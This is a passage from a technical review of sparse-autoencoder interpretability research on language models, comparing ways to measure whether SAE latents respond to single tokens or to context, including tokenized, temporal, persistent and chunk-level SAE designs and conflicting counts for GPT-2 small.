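| Public GPT-2 dictionary | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
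| TopK with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The table raised complexity by 1.8 points for the standard design and 1.3 for TopK. But the public dictionary, which has no table, scored 1.4 points higher than Dooms and Wilhelm's own standard SAE, so other differences in training can evidently matter as much as the table. They also warn that 20 latents per SAE is a small sample.

### An untrained table and more dead latents

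In the layer 8 comparison, the standard SAE's lookup table mistakenly stayed at its starting values during training, so the comparison is a poor test of the full method for that design. If the blind rating used the same SAE, its complexity score of 2.9 suggests that fixed vectors from single tokens are enough to change which latents the SAE learns.

Tokenized SAEs also had up to twice as many dead latents as an ordinary TopK SAE, though sometimes the number was about the same. Dooms and Wilhelm report that 10–50% of latents were dead in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2, with fewer in later layers. They hadn't yet tried the usual remedies, such as an extra training loss that revives inactive latents.

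Dead latents lower the percentage of single-token latents without making the dictionary more contextual, because they don't respond to any token. If half the latents were dead and the 5% referred to the whole dictionary, up to 10% of the live latents could respond to a single token. This is still far below 76%, but the comparison should include only live latents from both dictionaries.

### Whether the gain comes from a larger dictionary

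For GPT-2, the table contains 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 39 million parameters. The encoder and decoder of a dictionary with 12,288 latents together have about 19 million, so adding the table triples the total size. A table for Gemma-2-2B, which has a larger vocabulary, would have about 590 million parameters, nearly eight times as many as a dictionary with 16,384 latents. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest keeping only the most common tokens if memory is a problem, but they didn't test this.

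A commenter on the forum post asked whether an ordinary SAE would do as well if it had 50,000 more latents. The commenter proposed comparing two SAEs of similar total size, both trained on 300 million tokens. One would be an ordinary SAE with about 56,000 latents, 30 of them active. The other would have the table and about 6,000 latents, with 29 active instead of 30 to account for the table's vector.

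Dooms and Wilhelm agreed that the suggestion was fair but had only a partial answer. With 30 active latents, a tokenized SAE with 6,144 latents had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary one with 49,152. However, they had trained the larger SAE on only 130 million tokens, and its error was falling slightly faster near the end of training. A bug had also left the lookup tables untrained in most of this comparison, although Dooms and Wilhelm included results for a correctly trained table.

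Tokenized and ordinary SAEs are hard to match exactly in size because a table vector isn't equivalent to a latent. As Dooms and Wilhelm pointed out, a table vector has no encoder and always has the same strength. The tokenized SAE in their comparison has about 15% more dictionary vectors than the ordinary one but only about 48 million parameters, compared with 75 million, so its advantage doesn't come from having more parameters. It isn't known whether that advantage would persist with longer training.

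The exchange also produced an estimate of how many ordinary latents resemble table vectors. In the dictionary with 49,152 latents, about 25% had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.9 with a table vector, and in smaller dictionaries the share was as high as 66%. The number of such latents may still rise with dictionary size, since 25% of 49,152 is 12,288, the total number of latents in a dictionary a quarter of the size. But 0.4 is a low threshold for activation vectors, which often share a common component. The estimate is also based on decoder directions, so it doesn't show when these latents fire.

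### Scoring a layer or a dictionary

We can use the table to measure how much a whole layer's activations depend on the current token, without training an SAE. We compute each token's mean activation vector on one set of documents, use these means to predict the vectors in another set, and record the share of variance they explain. Because this score is for whole vectors, the share explained along a single latent's direction can be very different.

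Positions with massive activations can distort this score, as they do for single latents, and they can similarly distort the error of a trained SAE. Delisle and Tan show that if one direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the error on everything else is about 1 / (1 − w) times the reported error. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A table could considerably improve the reconstruction of ordinary words while barely changing the total variance explained. It is best to exclude the positions with massive activations or measure the error outside the dominant direction.

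We can score a dictionary by training it with and without a table at the same L0 and comparing the errors on new text. A large improvement suggests that the ordinary dictionary used much of its capacity to represent tokens. Results from different models are easier to compare if we report how many fewer active latents the tokenized SAE needs to reach the same error. As a control, we could also train with a table indexed by the previous token. If this improved the reconstruction as much as the original table, the gain would not be specific to the current token.

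The learned balance is another possible score. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate it from the trained table as the average over tokens of

(u(t) · T(t)) / ‖u(t)‖²

The value is 1 if the table contains all of u(t) and 0 if it contains none. In GPT-2, it moved towards 0.6 in the middle layers and 0.5 in the later ones. In Pythia-1.4B, it moved towards 0.45 and 0.4. These differences could mean the token contributes less in deeper layers and in the larger model.

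However, the final balance depends on its starting value. Dooms and Wilhelm describe one run in which the balance moved towards 0.3 and another, with a different starting value, in which it rose towards 0.5 and the loss was lower. The least-squares solution helps to explain this, because the latents and the table can divide a token's mean vector between them in many ways. A balance of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the activation comes from the token. We should compare balances only between runs with the same starting value, and check several starting values for each layer.

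Training also changes the table's vectors from their initial values, u(t). Dooms and Wilhelm took the last activation vector of 128-token prompts and looked for the most similar table vector. This identified the last token in 98% of cases at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10. With the original u(t) vectors, the figures were only 77% and 35%, although the median cosine similarity between a trained vector and its own u(t) was 0.91. Token identity is thus easy to recover from the activation even in late layers, so an SAE's encoder has enough information to learn lexical latents if they reduce the loss.

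### Scoring a single latent

We can't use the table to score a single latent directly, because adding the table changes the whole dictionary. We have to look for the same latent in SAEs trained with and without a table, usually by comparing decoder directions. If a latent for "told" appears only in the SAE without one, the table may have replaced it, but the latent might also be missing for other reasons.

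Many latents disappear when only the random starting point changes. In the 96 GPT-2 SAEs of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a latent had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, where a match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, 44% to 68% of latents reappeared, depending on the model.

Latents tied to the form of a word are especially likely to disappear from one run to the next. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found the word "substring" in 38.9% of automatic explanations of latents that reappeared in almost no other run, compared with 11.3% for latents that reappeared in nearly all. Comparing one ordinary SAE with one tokenized SAE would therefore tend to exaggerate the table's effect on lexical latents.

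Retraining both designs several times helps correct for this. Suppose a latent reappears in six of ten new runs without a table and in none of ten with one. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. The latent's absence from a single run with a table would be much weaker evidence, because it would also be missing from about 40% of runs without one.

The matching method can also affect the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares pairing each latent with its most similar counterpart to requiring a one-to-one assignment, and finds similar results for most latents. Average similarity between runs fell with more latents or more active ones, and rose with longer training. A table speeds up training and can change how many latents are alive, so it could affect the match rate even for latents unrelated to tokens.

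Matching by decoder direction would also miss the reversed word-in-context latent described above. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −1 with the original, so it would count as a new latent even though both represent the same distinction. We should check for opposite directions and compare activations on the same texts. For an existing latent, measuring the variance explained by token identity takes much less compute and requires no retraining. This gives the share of the latent's variance that an ideal table would replace.

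### Temporal SAEs

Later designs use the fact that a text's subject usually changes more slowly than its words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that because ordinary SAEs treat every position independently, they often recover token-specific latents, such as one for "The" at the start of sentences. They assign 20% of latents to a high-level group, which has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, and 80% to a low-level group, which adds what is missing.

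An additional loss makes the high-level activations similar at adjacent positions in the same text and dissimilar between different texts. Without the second part, the high-level latents could stay constant everywhere. Nothing directly constrains the low-level latents, which can represent individual words, grammar or anything else that changes quickly.

Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the latents to predict the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did better than ordinary ones on subject and question, with little or no drop in accuracy on part of speech. Replacing the additional loss with a simple penalty on changes between adjacent positions lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for the subject and 10 for the question. This is good evidence that the additional loss helps the latents represent context.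 But part of speech isn't the same as token identity, and the tests don't show how many latents are lexical.

The separation between the two groups may also be less reliable than these results suggest. Bhalla and colleagues measured how abruptly activations change (lower is smoother) and found 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group in Pythia-160M. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trained its own Temporal SAEs on the same model and found the opposite order, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level group. For Gemma-2-2B, both papers report 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group.

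*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and Sai Sumedh R., 2025) divides each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a residual with new information. A lookup table does roughly the reverse, predicting the activation from the current token and leaving the context to the latents. If the context makes a word likely, some information about that word could fall into the predictable part, so the residual isn't a pure measure of token identity.

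### Persistent SAEs

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) doesn't assign latents to groups in advance. Each latent i has a state sᵢ, which combines its previous state with its new activation aᵢ:

sᵢ(n) = λᵢ · sᵢ(n − 1) + (1 − λᵢ) · aᵢ(n)

The decoder rebuilds the vector from these states. The SAE learns a persistence λᵢ between 0 and 0.999 for each latent. When λᵢ is 0, the state is the current activation, as in an ordinary SAE. When λᵢ is 0.99, half of the state remains after 69 tokens.

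Most latents were fast, and a few were slow. The fast latents often responded to letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns, and were more active on nouns than the frequency of nouns would predict. Slow latents were more active on punctuation and conjunctions, and their states predicted the subject of the text well. Automatic explanations also worked better for fast latents. In Pythia-160M, they scored 0.93 for the fastest half and 0.84 for the slowest 1%.

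A slow latent can still be lexical, because the persistence applies only after the encoder has computed the new activation. Suppose a latent with a persistence of 0.99 fires only on the word "cell", and on every occurrence of it. Its new activation aᵢ is lexical, but its state sᵢ stays high for dozens of tokens after the word and so depends on the context. It should therefore be clear whether a score of token dependence uses aᵢ or sᵢ. Comparing the two would also show whether the latent detects a topic at each position or stays active because of an earlier word.

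### Chunk-level SAEs

Wang and colleagues (September 2026) average the activation vectors over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the average. In a chunk of 128 tokens, the contribution of a word that occurs once shrinks to 1/128 of its original size, while anything present at every position keeps its full size. Their Mean-Chunk design reconstructs this average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both. The model processes the neighbouring chunks separately.

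A latent counted as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating texts shared a concept that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. In samples of 1,000 latents from each dictionary, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents and 17.2% of latents from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE met this standard. The other 82.8% of BatchTopK latents aren't necessarily lexical, since latents without a clear or well-supported meaning also fail the test.

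The difference was larger for backtracking in texts that contained no cue words such as "wait". The best Mean-Chunk latent detected backtracking in 66% of these texts, while the best latents in the BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs each detected it in less than 5%. On the original texts, which still had the cue words, Temporal SAEs had the highest recall across the types of reasoning tested. This suggests that token-level latents can detect reasoning well as long as the usual words accompany it.

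Averaging doesn't remove a word that occurs in every sentence, so Mean-Chunk still has to reconstruct that word's contribution. Cross-Chunk reduces this problem only if the neighbouring chunk uses different words. Each activation also describes a whole chunk, so activations can't be grouped by current token. A comparable test would replace individual words in the chunk while preserving its meaning, and check whether the latent's activation changes.

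## Where the scores disagree and what each disagreement shows

The table below lists the scores for the four example latents in the artificial corpus. The two meanings of token 1 are its medical and non-medical uses. The results for token 1 alone are only expectations, because every position in the corpus has some context.

| Score | Single word | Word class | Word in context | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
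| Variance explained by token identity | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Token entropy (bits) | 0 | 2.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Firing rate on token 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Firing rate on other tokens | 0% | 44% | 0% | 50% |
| Response to two meanings of token 1 | Sense-blind | Sense-blind | Sense-selective | Sense-selective |
| Token 1 alone | Probably fires | Probably fires | Uncertain | Probably off |
| Token 1 inserted into non-medical text | Fires | Fires | Off | Off |
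| Medical text without tokens 1–5 | Off | Off | Off | Fires |
| Variance left by an ideal lookup table | 0% | 0% | 53% | 100% |

Explained variance and token entropy together distinguish all four latents, though no single row does. The current token explains all of the word-class latent's variance, but by token entropy the latent's activation is spread over several tokens. The word-in-context latent's activation is concentrated on one token, but the current token explains less than half of its variance.

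### How base rates connect the scores

Explained variance and same-word comparisons depend on how often a latent fires when a given token occurs. Token entropy depends on how often a given token occurs when the latent fires. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

P(fire | token) = P(token | fire) × P(fire) / P(token)

The last two terms are base rates, meaning how often the latent fires at all and how often the token occurs at all. For token 1, the four latents have these values:

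| Latent | P(token 1, given firing) | P(fire) | P(token 1) | P(fire, given token 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Word class | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Word in context | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Topic | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The word-in-context latent fires only on token 1, and on just half of its occurrences. The word-class latent fires on token 1 only a fifth of the time, but it fires five times as often as the token occurs, so that fifth is enough to cover every occurrence.

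We can write explained variance in the same terms. Suppose a latent always fires with the same strength. Let p be its firing rate, qₜ the frequency of token t, and sₜ the share of the latent's firing that falls on t. By Bayes' rule, the latent fires on a share sₜp / qₜ of the occurrences of t. Putting this into the between-token variance and dividing by the total variance, p(1 − p), gives

explained variance = p / (1 − p) × (Σ sₜ² / qₜ − 1)

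For the word-class latent, explained variance is 0.5 / 0.5 × (5 × 0.2² / 0.1 − 1) = 1. For the word-in-context latent, it is 0.05 / 0.95 × (1² / 0.1 − 1) = 0.47. Token entropy depends only on the shares sₜ, while explained variance also depends on p and qₜ, so two latents with the same token entropy can have very different explained variance.

The difference is largest for common words. Suppose "by" makes up 0.5% of a text and a latent fires on 0.01% of positions, always on "by". It fires on only 2% of the occurrences of "by", so its explained variance is about 0.02. Another latent fires just as rarely, but always on a surname that makes up 0.01% of the text. It fires on every occurrence of the surname, so its explained variance is 1, although both latents have a token entropy of 0.

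Explained variance determines token entropy in one case, when it is exactly 0. The latent then fires equally often on every token, so each token's share of the latent's firings matches its frequency in the text, and the latent's token entropy equals the entropy of the text. If the sample is large enough, an entropy well below that of the text therefore shows that firing depends on the token to some extent, but not how much.

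### Latents for "by", "at" and full stops

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found many latents that fire on one word in narrow contexts. They compared two ways to train an SAE on the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small. A standard SAE learns to reconstruct the activations at that layer. Their end-to-end version learns to preserve the model's predictions when the SAE's output replaces those activations, and to keep the activations in later layers similar.

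In the standard SAE, separate latents responded most strongly to "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by", "Directed by" and "killed by". The corresponding end-to-end latents responded to "by" or "from" in a much broader range of contexts. The latents for "at" differed similarly. One standard latent responded to phrases such as "announced at" and "presented at", and another to "at" in technical text.

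These latents probably have a token entropy close to 0 and low explained variance. If the 31 standard latents in the "by" group split the word's occurrences equally, each would fire on about 3% of them and have an explained variance of about 0.03. A study that used only entropy would classify all 31 as lexical, although context determines which one fires. Braun and colleagues based their descriptions on strong activations, so the true values could differ if the latents also respond weakly to other uses of "by".

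They found these groups by plotting the latents of both SAEs on a two-dimensional map, where latents with similar directions are close together. Their counts are weaker evidence than their descriptions, as a comparison with the total number of live latents shows:

| Group of latents | Standard | End-to-end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "by" or "from" | 31 | 20 | 1.6 |
| "at" | 19 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Punctuation before a new idea | 75 | 22 | 3.4 |
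| All live latents | About 26,000 | About 15,000 | 1.7 |

The standard SAE has more latents for "by" and "at", but only in proportion to its larger number of live latents, so the evidence for finer splitting comes from the narrower contexts rather than the counts. The ratio for punctuation is twice as high, but Braun and colleagues selected some regions of the map because one type of SAE dominated them, which could exaggerate the difference.

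The scores disagree even more clearly on the punctuation latents. One fires on full stops and newlines in technical text, where the next word might be "Additionally" or "Specifically". Another fires on full stops in baking recipes, where it might be "Then" or "Afterwards". Their activations fall on very few distinct tokens, so their entropy is low. But full stops are common in all kinds of text, so knowing that the current token is a full stop hardly helps to predict whether either latent is active; both depend mainly on the subject of the text.

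### Vocabulary diversity and locality

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) classified latents on two separate scales in *ContextBench*, a benchmark of methods for rewriting a text so that it activates a chosen latent. Vocabulary diversity describes how many different words activate a latent. Locality describes whether the activation is confined to single tokens or extends over a whole paragraph, as it does for a latent that detects French. The team selected the latents by hand from public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, all from the middle or later layers.

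They also classified latents by how often they fire. Adding up the counts over the three levels of firing frequency gives:

| Vocabulary diversity | Local | Regional | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 25 | 29 | 15 |
| High | 12 | 18 | 27 |

These counts add up to 207, two more than the 205 latents in the benchmark. The two scales tend to agree, but 16 latents respond to few words over long stretches of text, and 12 respond sharply to many different words. The table doesn't show how common these combinations are, because Graham and colleagues looked for at least two latents of every kind.

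Vocabulary diversity is close to what token entropy measures, although a human judge can treat a word class as one item. One of the benchmark's examples of low diversity is a numeral detector, whose token entropy could be high. Locality has no direct equivalent among the token-dependence scores and is closer to the persistence that Persistent SAEs learn for each latent.

Neither scale measures how well the token predicts the activation. A local latent with a diverse vocabulary might be lexical, firing on every celebrity's surname, or contextual, firing on any word that follows "should not". A global latent with low diversity could fire on nearly every comma in a legal document and on none elsewhere. Explained variance would distinguish the surname latent from the other two.

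The benchmark also gives evidence that a latent's strongest natural examples can misrepresent what it responds to. Graham and colleagues used an optimisation method that replaces tokens one at a time to increase the activation while keeping the text reasonably fluent. The best version reached an average of 3.8 times the highest activation among the stored natural examples. In one case, the stored examples suggested a latent for recent celebrities, but optimised texts featuring famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another latent had a misleading description and fired mostly on the number "1".

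Optimised texts activated latents more strongly than natural examples did, and the gap was larger for latents with a diverse vocabulary. Token entropy calculated from the strongest natural examples may therefore be least reliable for those latents, because the examples cover only part of what activates them.

### Conflicting counts for GPT-2 small

Two studies of public GPT-2 small dictionaries disagree widely on how many latents respond to single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that 35–45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, based on tests that run each token alone. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports 1.48%, based on how far one word dominates a latent's top activations. Nearly all of the latents it counts are in layer 0.

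Both studies used the same release, so the difference must come from the measurements. Dooms and Wilhelm call the release RES-JB and credit it to Joseph Bloom, as do Cho and colleagues. Cho and colleagues list 24,576 latents in each of 12 layers, and Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, which also names Bloom, gives the same number for layer 0.

The published percentages differ by a factor of about 24 to 30, but the 1.48% divides a count from all 12 layers by the size of one layer, while Dooms and Wilhelm's match rates and hand labels are for layer 8. The table shows what happens when we change one choice at a time:

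| What counts as a single-token latent | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict dominance rules, published denominator | 364 of 24,576 | 1.48% |
| Strict rules, all layers | 364 of 294,912 | 0.12% |
| Strict rules, layer 8 only | 1 of 24,576 | 0.004% |
| Word fragments allowed, all layers | 4,227 of 294,912 | 1.4% |
| Word fragments allowed, loosest thresholds, all layers | 12,847 of 294,912 | 4.4% |
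| Hand labels at layer 8, ordinary words only | 5 of 21 | 24% |
| Hand labels at layer 8, any single token | 9 of 21 | 43% |
| Hand labels at layer 8, including groups of tokens | 13 of 21 | 62% |

Correcting the denominator and comparing results at the same layer makes the disagreement much larger. At layer 8, 35–45% would be about 8,600 to 11,100 latents, but only one latent meets the strict rules.

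Word fragments explain only part of this. Of the nine latents that Dooms and Wilhelm labelled as single-token, five are for ordinary words: "in", "recipe", "told", "example" and "With". The sample is only 21 latents, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for five out of 21 is 11%, or about 2,600 latents in the layer.

Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the gap ratio and lexical purity. If the 20 top entries are text positions, the gap rule would probably reject a latent for "told", as it does the "Security" latent. If they are different vocabulary items, the purity rule would probably reject it, because passing requires at least 12 of the 20 to be forms of "told", and changing the capitals and the leading space gives only about six.

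Counting layer 8 latents by purity alone, with text positions as entries, would show how many the gap rule rejects. With fragments allowed, lowering the minimum gap from 0.3 to 0.15 and the minimum purity from 0.6 to 0.4 triples the number of latents that pass both, from 4,227 to 12,847.

The automatic explanations also suggest that the strict rules miss many single-word latents. Cho and colleagues report that the explanation contains the top token for 64% of the latents that pass their rules and 8% of those that fail. If the rate is also 64% for single-word latents that fail, and zero for all other latents that fail, then 8 / 64 = 12.5% of the latents that fail are single-word latents. This is only a rough estimate, because an explanation of a topic latent can also mention its top token, but it is about 100 times the corrected share of 0.12%.

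The higher estimate is also somewhat uncertain. The paper on tokenized SAEs gives 24% as the share of layer 8 latents that no single token activates, but in their forum post, Dooms and Wilhelm give about 24% as the share that no short sequence activates. Both can be correct only if hardly any latents need two or more tokens, which seems unlikely because their hand labels include several latents for pairs of tokens. If the 24% refers to all short sequences, fewer than 76% of latents would respond to a single token, and an estimate based on that share would also be lower.

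### A known answer in layer 0

Layer 0 of this release is useful for checking a score because the right answer is known. Neuronpedia lists the SAE's input as the residual stream before the first block. No attention has happened yet, so earlier tokens can't affect the activations. GPT-2 has only added a vector for the position in the text to each token's embedding. Every live latent in layer 0 is therefore lexical unless it tracks position.

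The strict rules find 331 single-token latents in layer 0, or 1.35%. The other 98.65% don't respond to context either. They may respond to word classes, word fragments or position, they may be dead, or they may be single-token latents that the rules missed. So we can't infer where lexical latents are in general from the fact that 91% of single-token latents are in layer 0. Cho and colleagues suggest that single-token latents are concentrated there because layer 0 encodes token identity before attention mixes in other positions. That may explain some of the decline in later layers, but the count falls from 331 to 17 after a single layer, even though token identity remains easy to recover from GPT-2's activations in much later layers.

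Layer 0 provides a simple check on a new score. Explained variance should be close to 1 for almost every live latent, apart from those affected by position. Token entropy can take any value, because a latent that fires on a large class of words is still lexical. If a same-word test classifies many layer 0 latents as context-dependent, the test probably has the wrong activation threshold or mishandles split words or the first position.

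The test can also reveal more specific problems. Cho and colleagues list a layer 0 latent for "Manhattan" that fires on 0.011% of positions, and forms of that word make up 87% of its top entries. If the same share applies to all of its activations, it fires on "Manhattan" at about 0.0096% of positions. This should be close to the word's frequency in the same text, because context can't switch the latent off. If the word were three times as common, the latent would have to be missing some of the word's spellings or be affected by the word's position in the text.

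### Do larger dictionaries have more lexical latents?

On GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm found that latents respond to fewer single tokens as the dictionary grows. The strict dominance rules show the same trend. Cho and colleagues report that the share of single-token latents rises from 0.8% to 1.48% (from about 25 to 364 latents) when the dictionary grows from 4 to 32 times the length of the activation vector. Yet Ait Hou and Hwa found that the share of sense-blind latents changed by less than five percentage points between dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents.

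These results are compatible, because a dictionary can become more specific in different ways:

| Change in a larger dictionary | Explained variance | Token entropy | Sense-blind share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word class splits into single words | Stays at 1 | Falls | Unchanged |
| A word splits into two equally common meanings | Falls from 1 to about 0.5 | Stays at 0 | Falls |
| A word splits into many narrow contexts | Falls close to 0 | Stays at 0 | Depends on the activity cutoff |

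Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for "foot", "church" and "kick", and a larger one has a separate latent for each word. The number of tokens per latent falls from three to one. But each word still activates one latent regardless of the word's meaning, so the sense-blind share is still 100%. Dooms and Wilhelm's test would detect this split, but Ait Hou and Hwa's would not. If a latent for "bank" instead split into one for money and one for rivers, the sense-blind share would fall and the number of tokens per latent would stay the same.

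Ait Hou and Hwa count a latent as active for a word only if it fires on more than 30% of the uses of at least one of the word's meanings. This cutoff hides the third kind of splitting. If a latent for the financial meaning of "bank" split into five latents that each covered a fifth of its uses, none of the five would be counted. The average number of active latents per word fell in all five layers they tested, for example from 18.6 to 15.2 at layer 8. The drop is consistent with such splitting, but differences in training could also cause it.

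The measure also covers only a small part of the dictionary. The larger dictionary has about 96,000 more latents, but fewer of its latents are active on an average test word. Nearly all of the additional latents must therefore respond to other words or to narrower contexts. The share of sense-blind latents among those active on a given word is about the same in both dictionaries, but the share across each whole dictionary could still differ.

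The studies also used different dictionaries. Ait Hou and Hwa tested an OpenAI release that reads the residual stream after each layer. Dooms and Wilhelm's comparison used a series that Bloom trained at layer 8. A direct test would compute both measures for dictionaries of several sizes from one series.

In a third result, from the benchmark by Minegishi and colleagues, accuracy at distinguishing meanings rose with dictionary size up to 49,152 latents, then levelled off. This seems to contradict the stable share of sense-blind latents, but most of the range between 32,000 and 128,000 latents lies above that size, where we would expect little change. The benchmark also considers only the strongest latent on each word, which could become more selective while many weaker ones remain sense-blind.

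Cho and colleagues' results also can't show whether the share of selected latents grows with dictionary size, because their rule for selecting latents by decoder direction caps the share at about 1%. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the share was 0.96% with about 16,000 latents and 1.00% with about 65,000, but the cap would have hidden any larger increase.

### Comparing scores on one dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm, Cho and colleagues, and Ait Hou and Hwa each applied their own tests to their own selection of latents, so we can't calculate how closely the scores agree from their published figures. Ait Hou and Hwa come closest to a direct comparison by testing whether form detectors are sense-blind, but those detectors are neurons rather than latents, and they report no corresponding figure for other neurons.

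They also recommend a sequence of two tests for SAE latents: check whether the strongest examples share a word, and if they do, test whether the latent distinguishes its meanings. This is a quick way to find word-in-context latents. However, it never reaches the second test for a latent that responds to 200 numerals, because its strongest examples don't share a word. Computing every score for every latent avoids this problem:

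1. Take a random sample of at least 1,000 live latents from one layer, and keep dense latents in a separate group.
2. Compute explained variance, token entropy and firing rates on the same text, with the same token units and activation threshold.
3. Run the latents' main tokens alone and in unrelated text. For words with two common meanings, compare the latent's firing rates on each.
4. Check the code on layer 0 of an SAE whose input comes before any attention.
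5. Calculate the rank correlation between each pair of scores, reversing entropy so that a high rank always means more lexical.
6. For each pair, find the 50 latents with the largest difference in rank in each direction, and mix them with 50 random ones. Read their texts without looking at the scores.

Rank correlation works well for comparing the scores because they have different units and often many extreme values. With 1,000 unrelated pairs of ranks, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so even small correlations are detectable. Resampling whole documents shows how much the result depends on the choice of text.

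The correlation between explained variance and reversed entropy depends as much on the mix of latents as on the scores themselves. It would be 1 in a dictionary with only single-word and topic latents, and −1 in one with only word-class and word-in-context latents. Equal numbers of all four types give 0.5. Because the mix may differ between layers, a high correlation in one layer doesn't justify dropping one of the scores in another.

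Firing rate can also create a correlation. Rare latents have few active positions, so their measured entropy tends to be too low and their explained variance is noisy. Calculating the correlations separately for latents with similar firing rates shows whether firing rate contributes to them.

The latents with conflicting scores are usually the most informative. Some common combinations have a likely explanation and a fairly cheap check:

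| Combination | Likely explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High explained variance, high entropy | A word class, or a topic with its own vocabulary | Rotate the tokens within each document |
| Low explained variance, low entropy | One word in some contexts | Compare firing rates on that word by meaning and subject |
| High explained variance, but off on the token alone | The end of a longer word, or a word that occurs in only one kind of text | Run the whole word alone, then insert it into other text |
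| Low explained variance, but fires on the token alone | A response to the start of a text | Put the token after at least 20 unrelated ones |
| Sense-blind, but low explained variance | A dense latent, or dependence on syntax or position | Measure firing rates on other words and within each meaning |
| Low entropy for the strongest examples, high entropy overall | A strong response to one word and weak responses to others | Recompute entropy at several activation cutoffs |

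When none of these explanations fits, we can use the optimisation method from *ContextBench* to search for fluent text that activates the latent without containing its usual words. Finding such text would show that those words aren't necessary, but failing to find it would be weaker evidence that they are, because the search often gets stuck before it finds the best text.

Results for each latent should include its explained variance, token entropy and firing rate. For example, the word-in-context latent has an explained variance of 0.47, an entropy of 0 bits and a firing rate of 5%. For a whole dictionary, a scatter plot of explained variance and entropy, or a table of counts for each combination, is better than two averages. The four example latents average 0.62 for explained variance and 1.41 bits for entropy, but none of them is close to both values.
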